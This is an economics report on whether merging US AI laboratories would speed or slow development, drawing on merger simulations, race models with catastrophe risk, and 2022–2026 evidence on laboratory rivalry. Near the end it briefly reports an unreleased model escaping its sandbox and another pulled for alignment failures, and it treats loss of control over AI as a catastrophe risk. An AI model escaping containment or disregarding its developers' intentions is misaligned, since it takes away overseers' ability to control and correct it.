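The imaginary planner in the last row chooses research to maximise the combined benefit to customers and producers, including gains that a company can't charge for. It is 45 percent faster than the two companies but spends eight times as much. A state-run project with the same aim might also spend far more than private companies would. But the simulation leaves out bureaucracy and political interference, so it doesn't show how well a state would carry out such a plan.

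Intel would innovate faster without AMD because processors are durable goods that don't wear out. In 2004, about 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. Even without AMD, Intel would have to compete with the chips it sold three years earlier, and it could sell to their owners again only by making something clearly better. It could also charge about 50 percent more, so each successful upgrade would bring in more money and justify more research. Customers would still be worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would outweigh the slightly faster progress.

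The result depends on Intel's need to win back its old customers. If first-time buyers arrived fast enough, that need would shrink, and the two companies together would innovate faster than Intel alone. They would also be faster if customers cared a great deal about quality and little about price, although Goettler and Gordon's estimates for processors are far from that point.

Unlike people who buy processors, most AI customers pay for access by the month or by the amount they use, so a laboratory doesn't have to persuade them to replace a model they already own. Many are also first-time buyers. Both facts weaken a sole producer's incentive to innovate quickly. Open models are more like old chips because people can download and keep them, so even a sole American laboratory would have to offer something better before it could charge for it.

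Goettler and Gordon also tried a version with goods that do not last, which resemble AI services more closely. This version reproduced the escape-competition and discouragement effects, but the inverted U disappeared because the leader in their model continues to do research and speeds it up as competition increases. The falling half of the curve therefore depends partly on the assumption that leaders stop doing research.

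Their simulations also suggest that evenly matched rivals don't always make faster progress. When they replaced AMD with an exact copy of Intel, progress slowed to 0.501 steps a quarter, because fiercer price competition made research less profitable. The results depended heavily on spillovers. At the level they estimated for Intel and AMD, a laggard can advance more easily than a leader, so the companies take turns in front and losing one round does little lasting harm. When they cut spillovers to 40 percent of that level, a lead became more valuable, and two equal companies progressed 11 percent faster than a monopolist. With no spillovers, the laggard eventually gave up, the leader reduced its effort, and the monopolist was faster again.

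In these simulations, two companies progress faster than one only when catching up is neither too easy nor too hard. How quickly AI laboratories can copy each other therefore matters at least as much as how close they are at any one moment.

Goettler and Gordon simulate a market in which AMD never existed, not one in which Intel merged with it. Intel therefore does not acquire AMD's engineers or factories, and it works on one product instead of two. A merged AI project would gain its rivals' staff and chips, and these figures do not include that benefit.

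### Mergers among the hard-disk makers

Igami and Uetake (2020) address the question more directly in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* because they study an industry that consolidated through mergers. About a dozen companies made hard-disk drives in 1996, and twenty years later only three remained. Competitors bought most of the others. Igami and Uetake quote Reggie Murray of the drive maker Ministor, who said most mergers were "to kill competitors, because it's cheaper to buy them".

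According to their 2019 slides, Igami and Uetake first estimated how demand for storage responds to its price. They then inferred each company's production costs from its market share, reasoning that when products are nearly identical, the company with the lowest costs sells the most. In their model, an innovation moves a company up one level of productivity, whether it is catching up or advancing the frontier. They estimated the costs of innovating, merging, entering the market and leaving it from how often companies did each.

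In the model, a merged company also gains one level of productivity on average, because it can use what both companies knew. This makes the test fairer to merging than the Intel study, although pooling chips in AI may bring a larger gain.

They then simulated the industry under different rules for when the authorities block a merger:

| Authorities block mergers once this many companies remain | Average number of companies | Total innovations | Average technological frontier |
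|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (they never block) | 5.80 | 45.45 | 13.62 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 47.84 | 13.71 |
| 3 (roughly the actual rule) | 6.24 | 48.79 | 13.73 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 50.48 | 13.75 |

If the authorities never block a merger, the industry produces 7 percent fewer innovations than under the actual rule. Most of that loss, 2.4 innovations out of 3.3, comes from allowing the last two companies to merge. Tightening the rule from three companies to six increases innovations by only 3 percent. Igami and Uetake call this pattern a plateau because the incentive to innovate rises steeply as competitors join a monopoly, then levels off.

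A blog post for the LSE explains why the effect of adding rivals levels off after four or five companies. The first few matter because a monopolist has no competitors to fear. After that, an extra rival changes little, since a strong company does not care whether its thirteenth competitor survives and a weak one expects to leave the industry anyway.

The last column matters most for speed because it tracks the frontier, the best technology any company has. It falls only from 13.73 to 13.62 when the authorities stop blocking mergers, so many of the lost innovations were probably companies catching up with each other, which would not have brought the next capability forward. The largest drop in both the frontier and the total comes with the last merger.

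These figures probably understate what a national merger would do to incentives. Even when the authorities allow every merger, the simulated industry has nearly six companies on average, because mergers happen gradually and the last ones come late. A government that combined its laboratories at once would have a single organisation from the start.

Companies in the simulation may also be able to sell out at a good price. Igami and Uetake find that this prospect attracts investment early on, although the later loss of competition outweighs that gain. In AI, the terms of a national merger could affect the speed of development before the merger took place. Laboratory owners would have a reason to keep investing if they expected generous payment, but a reason to stop if they expected seizure without compensation, which Spencer Ackerman proposes.

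Igami and Uetake opposed mergers that would leave only one or two companies in both versions of their paper, but the exact threshold for blocking mergers is less certain. In a 2016 draft, they concluded that authorities should stop mergers once five or fewer companies remain. In the later version, they found little difference between stopping at three and stopping at six.

The hard-disk and Intel studies reach opposite conclusions about monopoly, perhaps partly because they treat old products differently. Hard drives are durable, as processors are, but people bought them mostly as part of a new computer, and processors and operating systems determined when they replaced it. Igami and Uetake therefore leave out competition from used drives. In the Intel study, competition from used processors is what pushes Intel to innovate when it has no rivals. On this point AI services look more like the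 hard-disk industry as Igami and Uetake model it, so the plateau in their results seems the better guide, though neither industry had automated research or chips that could switch between serving customers and running experiments.

### Why economists rarely see one company left

Both monopolies are simulated because a real shift to monopoly hardly ever happens. The Federal Trade Commission blocked every high-tech merger it reviewed from 1996 to 2011 that would have cut the number of companies from three to two or from two to one, according to the FTC record cited by Igami and Uetake. Bennato, Davies and colleagues describe their before-and-after evaluation in *Mergers and Innovation* (2018) as "relatively rare", even though it covers a smaller reduction, from five hard-disk makers to three.

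Other simulations are mostly consistent with the hard-disk study. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude from them that adding competitors to a monopoly raises an industry's total innovation until the gains level off. In car making, for instance, existing companies innovated less after a new one entered, but the industry innovated more. Another study of hard drives, covering 1981 to 1998, found that the replacement effect made established companies innovate less than new entrants. This suggests that a merged project run for profit would lose more speed if the government also stopped anyone from starting a new laboratory.

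All of these companies sold to ordinary customers. Griffith and Van Reenen also describe a study by Vivek Bhattacharya (2021) in which the buyer is the state, specifically the US Navy. The Navy pays several companies to propose a solution to a technical problem, chooses some of them to build prototypes, and gives at most one a production contract. Bhattacharya used the contract records to simulate other rules and found that letting more companies build prototypes would produce better innovations. The Navy admits fewer because it puts more weight on holding down its own costs.

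## How a race to be first changes the arrival date

The processor and hard-disk simulations count improvements over many years, but a country that wants one particular capability cares about when it arrives. Economists study arrival dates with a separate family of models, called race models, in which several teams work towards the same invention and the first to finish wins the prize.

### Paying once, or paying until somebody wins

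*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each choose how much to spend, which determines their arrival rate. The rates of independent firms add up, so if n firms each have rate h, the expected time to the first success is 1/(nh).

Success in this model is like rolling a six. A firm that has been trying for five years is no closer to it than one that started this morning, so nobody can pull ahead. (Races in which one side is visibly ahead work differently.)

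Loury found that once two firms are competing, each extra rival lowers every firm's chance of winning, so every firm spends less. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra firm adds more research than the others cut. He also found that each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it has no reason to count its rivals' losses. When a firm speeds up, part of its gain is a better chance at a prize that somebody would have won anyway, and its rivals lose that chance.

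Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) added a running cost that each firm pays until somebody wins. Each firm then works harder as rivals join, which reverses one of Loury's results. With more rivals the race ends sooner, so a firm pays for its fast pace over a shorter time, and a firm that holds back can expect to gain less.

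The table below loosely illustrates the two models with invented numbers. The prize is worth 1, and money loses value at a discount rate of 0.1 per unit of time. A team pays x²/2 for an arrival rate of x, either once or in every unit of time until the race ends.

| Rival teams | Rate of each team, running cost | Expected wait | Rate of each team, one-off cost | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
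| 1 | 0.36 | 2.79 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

An AI laboratory has both kinds of cost, since it commits money to data centres long before they produce anything and pays for salaries, electricity and rented chips while the work continues. With either kind, adding a second team changes the arrival date more than adding any later team. This resembles the hard-disk study, where most of the loss came from the last merger.

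### Three rivals or one owner

A merged project would keep the staff and chips of all its former rivals, so the first row of the table, which has only one team, doesn't describe one. A fairer comparison keeps the number of teams at three and changes only who owns them.

Suppose a team has arrival rate x and its rivals have a combined rate of a. Its expected payoff is

(x − x²/2) / (a + x + 0.1)

The numerator is the team's chance of winning in each unit of time, minus what it spends. Dividing by the denominator converts this flow into a present value, accounting for discounting and for the race ending as soon as anyone succeeds.

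As in the two-firm model, a team should raise x until the extra cost, which is again x, equals what success would add. Success brings in the prize of 1, but it also ends a race that was already worth something to the team. If U is the team's expected payoff from carrying on, success adds only 1 − U, so the best choice is

x = 1 − U

For three rivals, a equals 2x, and the condition becomes 2.5x² − 1.9x − 0.1 = 0. Each team chooses x ≈ 0.81 and expects a payoff of 0.19.

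A single owner of all three teams maximises their joint payoff, (3x − 3x²/2) / (3x + 0.1). The maximum satisfies 1.5x² + 0.1x − 0.1 = 0, so the owner runs each team at x ≈ 0.23 and expects a joint payoff of 0.77.

The rivals therefore expect the first success after 0.41 units of time and the single owner after 1.47, so rivalry shortens the expected wait by a factor of about 3.6. If the unit is a year, the wait is five months instead of almost eighteen. With one-off costs, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.3.

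The owner is slow because nobody can take the prize away. It already expects to collect 0.77, and an immediate success would add only 0.23. This is the replacement effect again, but here success replaces the prospect of a later win instead of existing sales.

A rival team has much more to gain from speeding up than a single owner does, mostly because it reduces the other teams' chances of winning. If one of the three teams raised its rate from 0.81 to 0.91, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to 36 percent, but the expected date would come forward by only 4 percent. All three teams have the same incentive. Together they expect an earlier date than the single owner, but a payoff of 0.57, which is about a quarter lower.

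The factor of 3.6 depends heavily on how patient the owner is. At a discount rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the single owner would run each team at 0.43, and rivalry would be only 1.9 times as fast. A government in a hurry would behave like an owner with a high discount rate.

### When losing also pays

In the example, the winner gets everything, which is an extreme assumption for AI. A laboratory that comes second can still sell its model, and if spillovers are large, it can soon offer much the same product as the winner.

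Suppose the same prize of 1 is divided so that the winner gets half and the two losers get a quarter each. Each rival then chooses a rate of 0.24, barely more than the 0.23 that a single owner would choose. If the winner's share falls below about 48 percent, the rivals become slower than the owner, because each would rather let another team pay for the work and collect a loser's share. Rivalry therefore speeds up this race only if the winner gets much more than each loser.

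*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that must decide whether to release a possibly dangerous AI system now or test it privately first. Releasing early brings a larger market share, which can push both companies to release too soon. But if their systems are likely to share the same flaws and private tests reveal little, each company may prefer to wait for the other's release to show whether the technology is safe. Competition can then delay releases that would have been worthwhile for the two companies together. The model covers the timing of releases, so it applies to development only by analogy.

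### Adding a foreign rival

Merging domestic laboratories does not remove a foreign rival. Suppose a foreign team has an arrival rate of 1 and would take the whole prize if it succeeded first. The payoff formula adds that rate to the discount rate, which effectively rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The domestic owner then moves faster because it could lose the prize by waiting.

| Foreign arrival rate | Each domestic team as a rival | Each domestic team under one owner | Expected domestic wait, rivals | Expected domestic wait, one owner | Advantage of rivalry |
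|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.2 times |

These waiting times assume that the foreign team has not already won. With a foreign rate of 1, the country wins 72 percent of the time with three rival teams and 63 percent of the time with one owner. A merger would lower the country's chance of being first by about nine percentage points, assuming, as the example does, that pooling doesn't make the teams more productive.

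The table holds the foreign team's pace fixed, but a real team would respond to what the domestic teams do. If the foreign team has the same costs as the domestic teams and chooses its own pace, it slows from 0.86 to 0.81 when the domestic teams merge, because it faces less competition. The advantage of rivalry is then a factor of about 1.6.

How much a foreign rival speeds up a merged project depends on how close the rival seems. The project's leaders have little reason to hurry if they think the foreign laboratory is years behind, but if they believe they could lose next month, the project moves nearly as fast as the separate teams would.

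### Scientists racing to publish protein structures

Race models are hard to test because researchers seldom record when they started a project or whether anyone else was working on it. Structural biology is an exception. Scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used its records to study 20,434 newly solved structures.

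Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own version of the protein when the first team's version became public, since both teams must then have been working at the same time. This identifies actual races in which both teams were close to finishing, but a scientist's behaviour depends on how likely a race seems beforehand. So they also estimated how attractive each protein looked in advance, using details such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result.

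Attractive proteins drew more competition. In the study, about 6 percent of structures at the 10th percentile of predicted interest ended up in a race, compared with about 10 percent at the 90th. Scientists also finished the structures at the 90th percentile about two and a half months sooner, which is 11 percent of the typical 1.8 years.

The structures completed faster were of lower quality. The archive records three measures of quality: how sharp the experimental data are, how well the proposed shape fits data the scientist set aside as a check, and how many of its angles are chemically implausible. On an index of these measures, the attractive structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

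Hill and Stein controlled for protein size in case more attractive proteins were harder to solve, and the results hardly changed. They also looked at publicly funded groups that map many proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups have little to gain from being first, and they took slightly longer over the attractive proteins. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

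The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. The archive records the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, but not the time spent growing a usable crystal, which is often the longest part. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the estimated time saved shrank to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant, while the loss of quality remained significant.

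The 11 percent saving is much smaller than the factor of 3.6 in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The study compares a somewhat higher risk of a race with a somewhat lower one, so it can't show what would happen if all rivalry disappeared. Teams that lose a race in this field also lose only part of the reward, less than in the example, which may help explain why they did not rush more. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

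The publicly funded groups deposited their structures on average more than a year sooner than other scientists did, regardless of the protein's appeal. This was partly because they rarely wrote a paper first and their proteins were smaller and simpler. So the comparison doesn't show that coordinated public research is faster, but it does show that a group can work quickly without caring who wins, if its mission is to get results out.

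The arrival date also depends on what counts as arriving. A rushed structure may not reach the standard that a careful one would have reached a few months later. Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Similarly, a race in AI could bring forward the first model that passes a test by more than it brings forward the first reliable one.

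### A fixed pool of resources, split between speed and safety

Several models from 2026 apply race theory directly to AI laboratories and add the risk of catastrophe, which the older models left out. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

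They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger part of them to speed. Total speed rises, and so does the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. A merger is very nearly the reverse case, since the merged project would hold the same chips and staff as the firms it replaced. It would move some of them from speed to safety and reach AGI later.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward. A merger gives the surviving organisation more resources than any one firm had, which speeds it up, but it also weakens the incentive to hurry. When total national resources are fixed, the weaker incentive outweighs the added resources. The model does not appear to include any further gain from running a single large effort.

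Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. This kind of rivalry makes AGI arrive sooner than any of the competitors wants.

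### Gan's takeoff model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect in months. His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory in the model has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It uses 5 percent for safety research, a constant share of its choosing for improving capability, and the rest for serving customers. The takeoff period carries a risk of catastrophe, either a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all of them. Safety knowledge builds up and lowers the danger at every later stage, so going slower can make the whole period safer.

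The reward for speed comes from a contest for commercial leadership. If laboratory n finishes at time Tₙ, its chance of winning the prize is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories)

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. At κ = 0, arriving early brings no advantage. As κ grows, the first to arrive becomes almost certain to win. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a laboratory that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. Every surviving laboratory also keeps some value of its own, so this contest is milder than a winner-take-all one.

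Suppose three laboratories must each decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. Let V be the danger that this delay would remove if all three waited.

1. Arriving a month later costs a laboratory 0.25 percent of its expected value through discounting.
2. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which costs another 2.5 percent.
3. If it waits alone, the danger falls by only a third of V, because the other two carry on as before.

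It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least about 8.3 percent a month. For N laboratories, a discount rate of r and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, this hurdle is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If one rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, the threshold for accepting a month of delay is much lower: V need only be at least r, or 0.25 percent. All the laboratories wait together, so the full V counts and nobody's chance of winning changes.

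| Arrangement | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

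A fifth laboratory would change nothing, because four already put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research.

### How to read the 18 and the 69 months

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calibrated κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The 18 months for three laboratories is therefore an input rather than a prediction. The model calculates how the date would change under a common rule or with a different number of laboratories.

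The 69 months are due almost entirely to the danger. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would raise the research share from 0.06 to 0.72 percent, and the takeoff period would last about 48 months by Gan's timing formula. Under a rule that could delay arrival by no more than a year, it would last 30 months.

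How many times faster racing is also depends on how long the takeoff period would last at full speed. If it would last 9 months, laboratories facing the same contest get through it in 7 months when they race and 63 under the common rule. If it would last 36 months, they take 39 months when they race and 84 under the common rule. Racing is therefore nine times as fast in the first case and about twice as fast in the second.

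Some features of the model exaggerate how far the research share can move. Customers bring in no revenue, so laboratories lose nothing by abandoning them and raising the share to 95 percent in a race. Laboratories can also cut the share to 0.06 percent without worrying about investors, or about researchers leaving for a more active employer. Such a cut amounts to a long pause in research while the number of chips keeps growing.

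The model's most important assumption for a merger is that each laboratory keeps its own computing power. Going from three laboratories to two removes one laboratory and its chips, whereas a merger would give those chips to the remaining laboratories. With N = 1, the hurdle formula gives 0.25 percent, the same as the common rule, so one laboratory with its original chips and no rivals would also take 69 months. A merged project would have three times as many chips, and their effect must be calculated separately.

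The model also has no foreign rival, but its results allow a rough estimate of the effect if the foreign laboratory is treated as one more contestant of equal strength. Three domestic laboratories and one foreign one make four contestants, which take 14.6 months. A merged project and the foreign laboratory make two, which take 27.7 months, still without any benefit from pooled chips. Domestic rivalry is then 1.9 times as fast as a merged project, compared with 3.8 times when there is no foreign laboratory. The ratio falls similarly in the worked race example, from 3.6 to 1.5, although the sole owner there is slow for a different reason.

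### Slowing down without merging

Gan's model also shows the effect of a less drastic measure, in which one of the three laboratories alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent. The other two respond by slowing from 50 to 35 percent. By his timing formula, they then finish after about 20 months, so one company's near-complete stop would delay the country by two months.

Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. In his model, they can even speed up slightly in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to going more carefully.

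Requiring more safety work could bring the date forward. If every laboratory has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, development becomes less dangerous, and racing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. They would then finish in about 16 months instead of 18, according to the timing formula. The extra computing power comes from customer services, which have no value in the model, so real companies would probably respond less strongly. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

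If all the laboratories instead published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This case of total spillovers shows that large spillovers can delay a race as well as reduce duplicated work. A real company would publish late and withhold some findings, which would restore some of the competition. Foreign laboratories could also read whatever it published.

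### Thrift, caution and slack

In all these models, rivals usually arrive sooner than a single owner, but the reason varies. In the worked race example, faster research costs more and nobody else can take the prize, so a patient owner saves money by waiting. A state-run project with a generous budget and an impatient president might behave very differently.

In Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a single owner develops AI more cautiously and slowly because it would bear all the harm from a catastrophe and has no rival to beat. Competition overrides this caution, so AI arrives sooner but with more danger. In Gan's main scenario, the three racing laboratories have a 25 percent chance of getting through the takeoff period without a catastrophe, compared with 94 percent under the common rule.

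Neither explanation involves managerial slack, the delay and waste that an organisation tolerates because nothing threatens it. Every team in these models works as efficiently as it can at its chosen pace. If competition sped up research by removing slack, the country could have the earlier date without cutting back on safety. The models provide no evidence that competition does this, so we can't use Gan's 69 months to measure how much slack a monopoly would develop.

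The distinction matters for a merger because a merged project's caution depends on what its managers believe. If they share Gan's estimate of the danger and care only about their own project's value, they go slowly. If they put no weight on the danger, his formula gives them no reason to wait, and they devote 95 percent of their computing power to research. With just one laboratory's chips, they would finish in 14.6 months instead of 69.

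## How rivalry has shaped AI laboratories' decisions since 2022

Race models assume that rivals are close enough to overtake one another and that each changes its pace when another does. Published test scores are a fair check on whether the American AI laboratories are that close. The evidence on whether they respond to each other's pace comes mostly from press reports and the companies' own statements.

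### How level the American laboratories are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models held first place from then until June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

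Seventeen models took first place in 28 months, but the lead changed between laboratories less often because OpenAI often overtook its own models. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI held first place for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the lead twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November. OpenAI kept improving its models while it was ahead, unlike the leader in the two-firm model.

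The leads were often tiny, though. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous best, and their scores differed by 0.3 points. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

Gaps in score are easier to judge when converted to time. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is about six months of progress. The table applies that rate to the best model from each laboratory in mid-2026.

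| Laboratory | Best model | Score | Distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 months |
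| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied for the lead that summer. The scores are too uncertain to rank Google and Meta reliably (the range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170), but xAI was clearly further behind.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the usual rate that is a lead of more than four months, but it lasted ten days at most. On 19 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2. Google had caught up as well, at least on a different scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Fable 5.2 moving past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence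 Index, another composite of tests.

These scores count a capability only from its release, which can be months after a laboratory first has it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead that spring, although the index ranked OpenAI first.

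### Plans that changed because of a rival

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had reassigned staff to build AI products in time for a conference in May. In January it reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and had set up a "green lane" to speed up its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March.

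ChatGPT led Google to release Bard sooner, but Google already had the underlying capability. It had shown LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021. We don't know how much sooner Bard came out, because Google never published the schedule it had before ChatGPT.

The evidence that DeepSeek hurried OpenAI is weaker than it first appears. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one and that anyone could download. A week later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. He may have brought other releases forward.

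The best-documented case is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later *The Information* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had declared his own "code red". He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The *Journal* later reported that side projects such as the Sora video generator would stop for eight weeks. According to *The Verge*, OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 earlier in December than planned. It came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

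Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Both accounts can be true if the model was nearly finished and OpenAI chose to release it a week or two early. On Epoch's index, the standard GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, or about eight days of progress.

Competition also seems to have shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, rather than the months they once had. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation probably explains part of the difference, but it would not explain why some outside testers had less than a week.

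Less testing lets a laboratory release a model sooner, but it usually doesn't speed up the development of new capabilities. It does so only if the laboratory would otherwise have waited for the results before training its next model. Moving staff can speed up or slow down that development. Google moved some of its researchers into product work, which may have slowed its longer-term research. OpenAI took people off advertising, but much of their new work was making ChatGPT faster and more reliable. These cases show that laboratories watch each other closely and react within weeks, but they are poor evidence that rivalry has brought any particular capability forward by a known amount.

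### Slowing down while rivals went on

If fear of losing decided everything, no laboratory would slow down alone. In 2026 two of them did.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. *Path to Astra*, the company's account, says that one type of training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's rivals carried on, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

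OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but pulled it because of what Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably do what its developers intended. Google was rolling out Gemini 4 Argon that same week. OpenAI offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at exactly Google's price, and had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by 19 November, so its customers waited at most seven weeks for a new flagship.

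A monopolist would probably have paused in both cases too, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous to its owner, and customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. These pauses show that competition does not override every safety concern, but they are not evidence of how a laboratory behaves when nothing has gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay is a better test. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Pretraining was originally due to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,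 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capability to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. This reduces the share of Anthropic's staff working on capability, much as allocating less computing to research reduces the share of its chips used for that work. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

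Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

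When Anthropic filed that prospectus, GPT-6 Astra still had the highest published score, but Anthropic presumably knew how good Fable 5.2 was, since it released the model two weeks later. A laboratory that expects to lead can give up six weeks more easily than one that is falling behind.

The six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, which will be hard to detect because the uncertainty in any single score is much larger. It may also hardly change when the country reaches a given level of capability, because OpenAI and Google are close enough to get there first. If a merged project made the same decision, the country would wait the full six weeks.

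### Competition as the stated reason for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. According to *Semafor* and the newsletter *Transformer*, the company dropped an earlier promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and few laboratories have stated so plainly that their caution depends on their rivals.

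According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Lawfare quotes a pledge of this kind from a market-leading company, which expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". As long as there is no way to verify what competitors are doing, such a pledge doesn't require a company to slow down.

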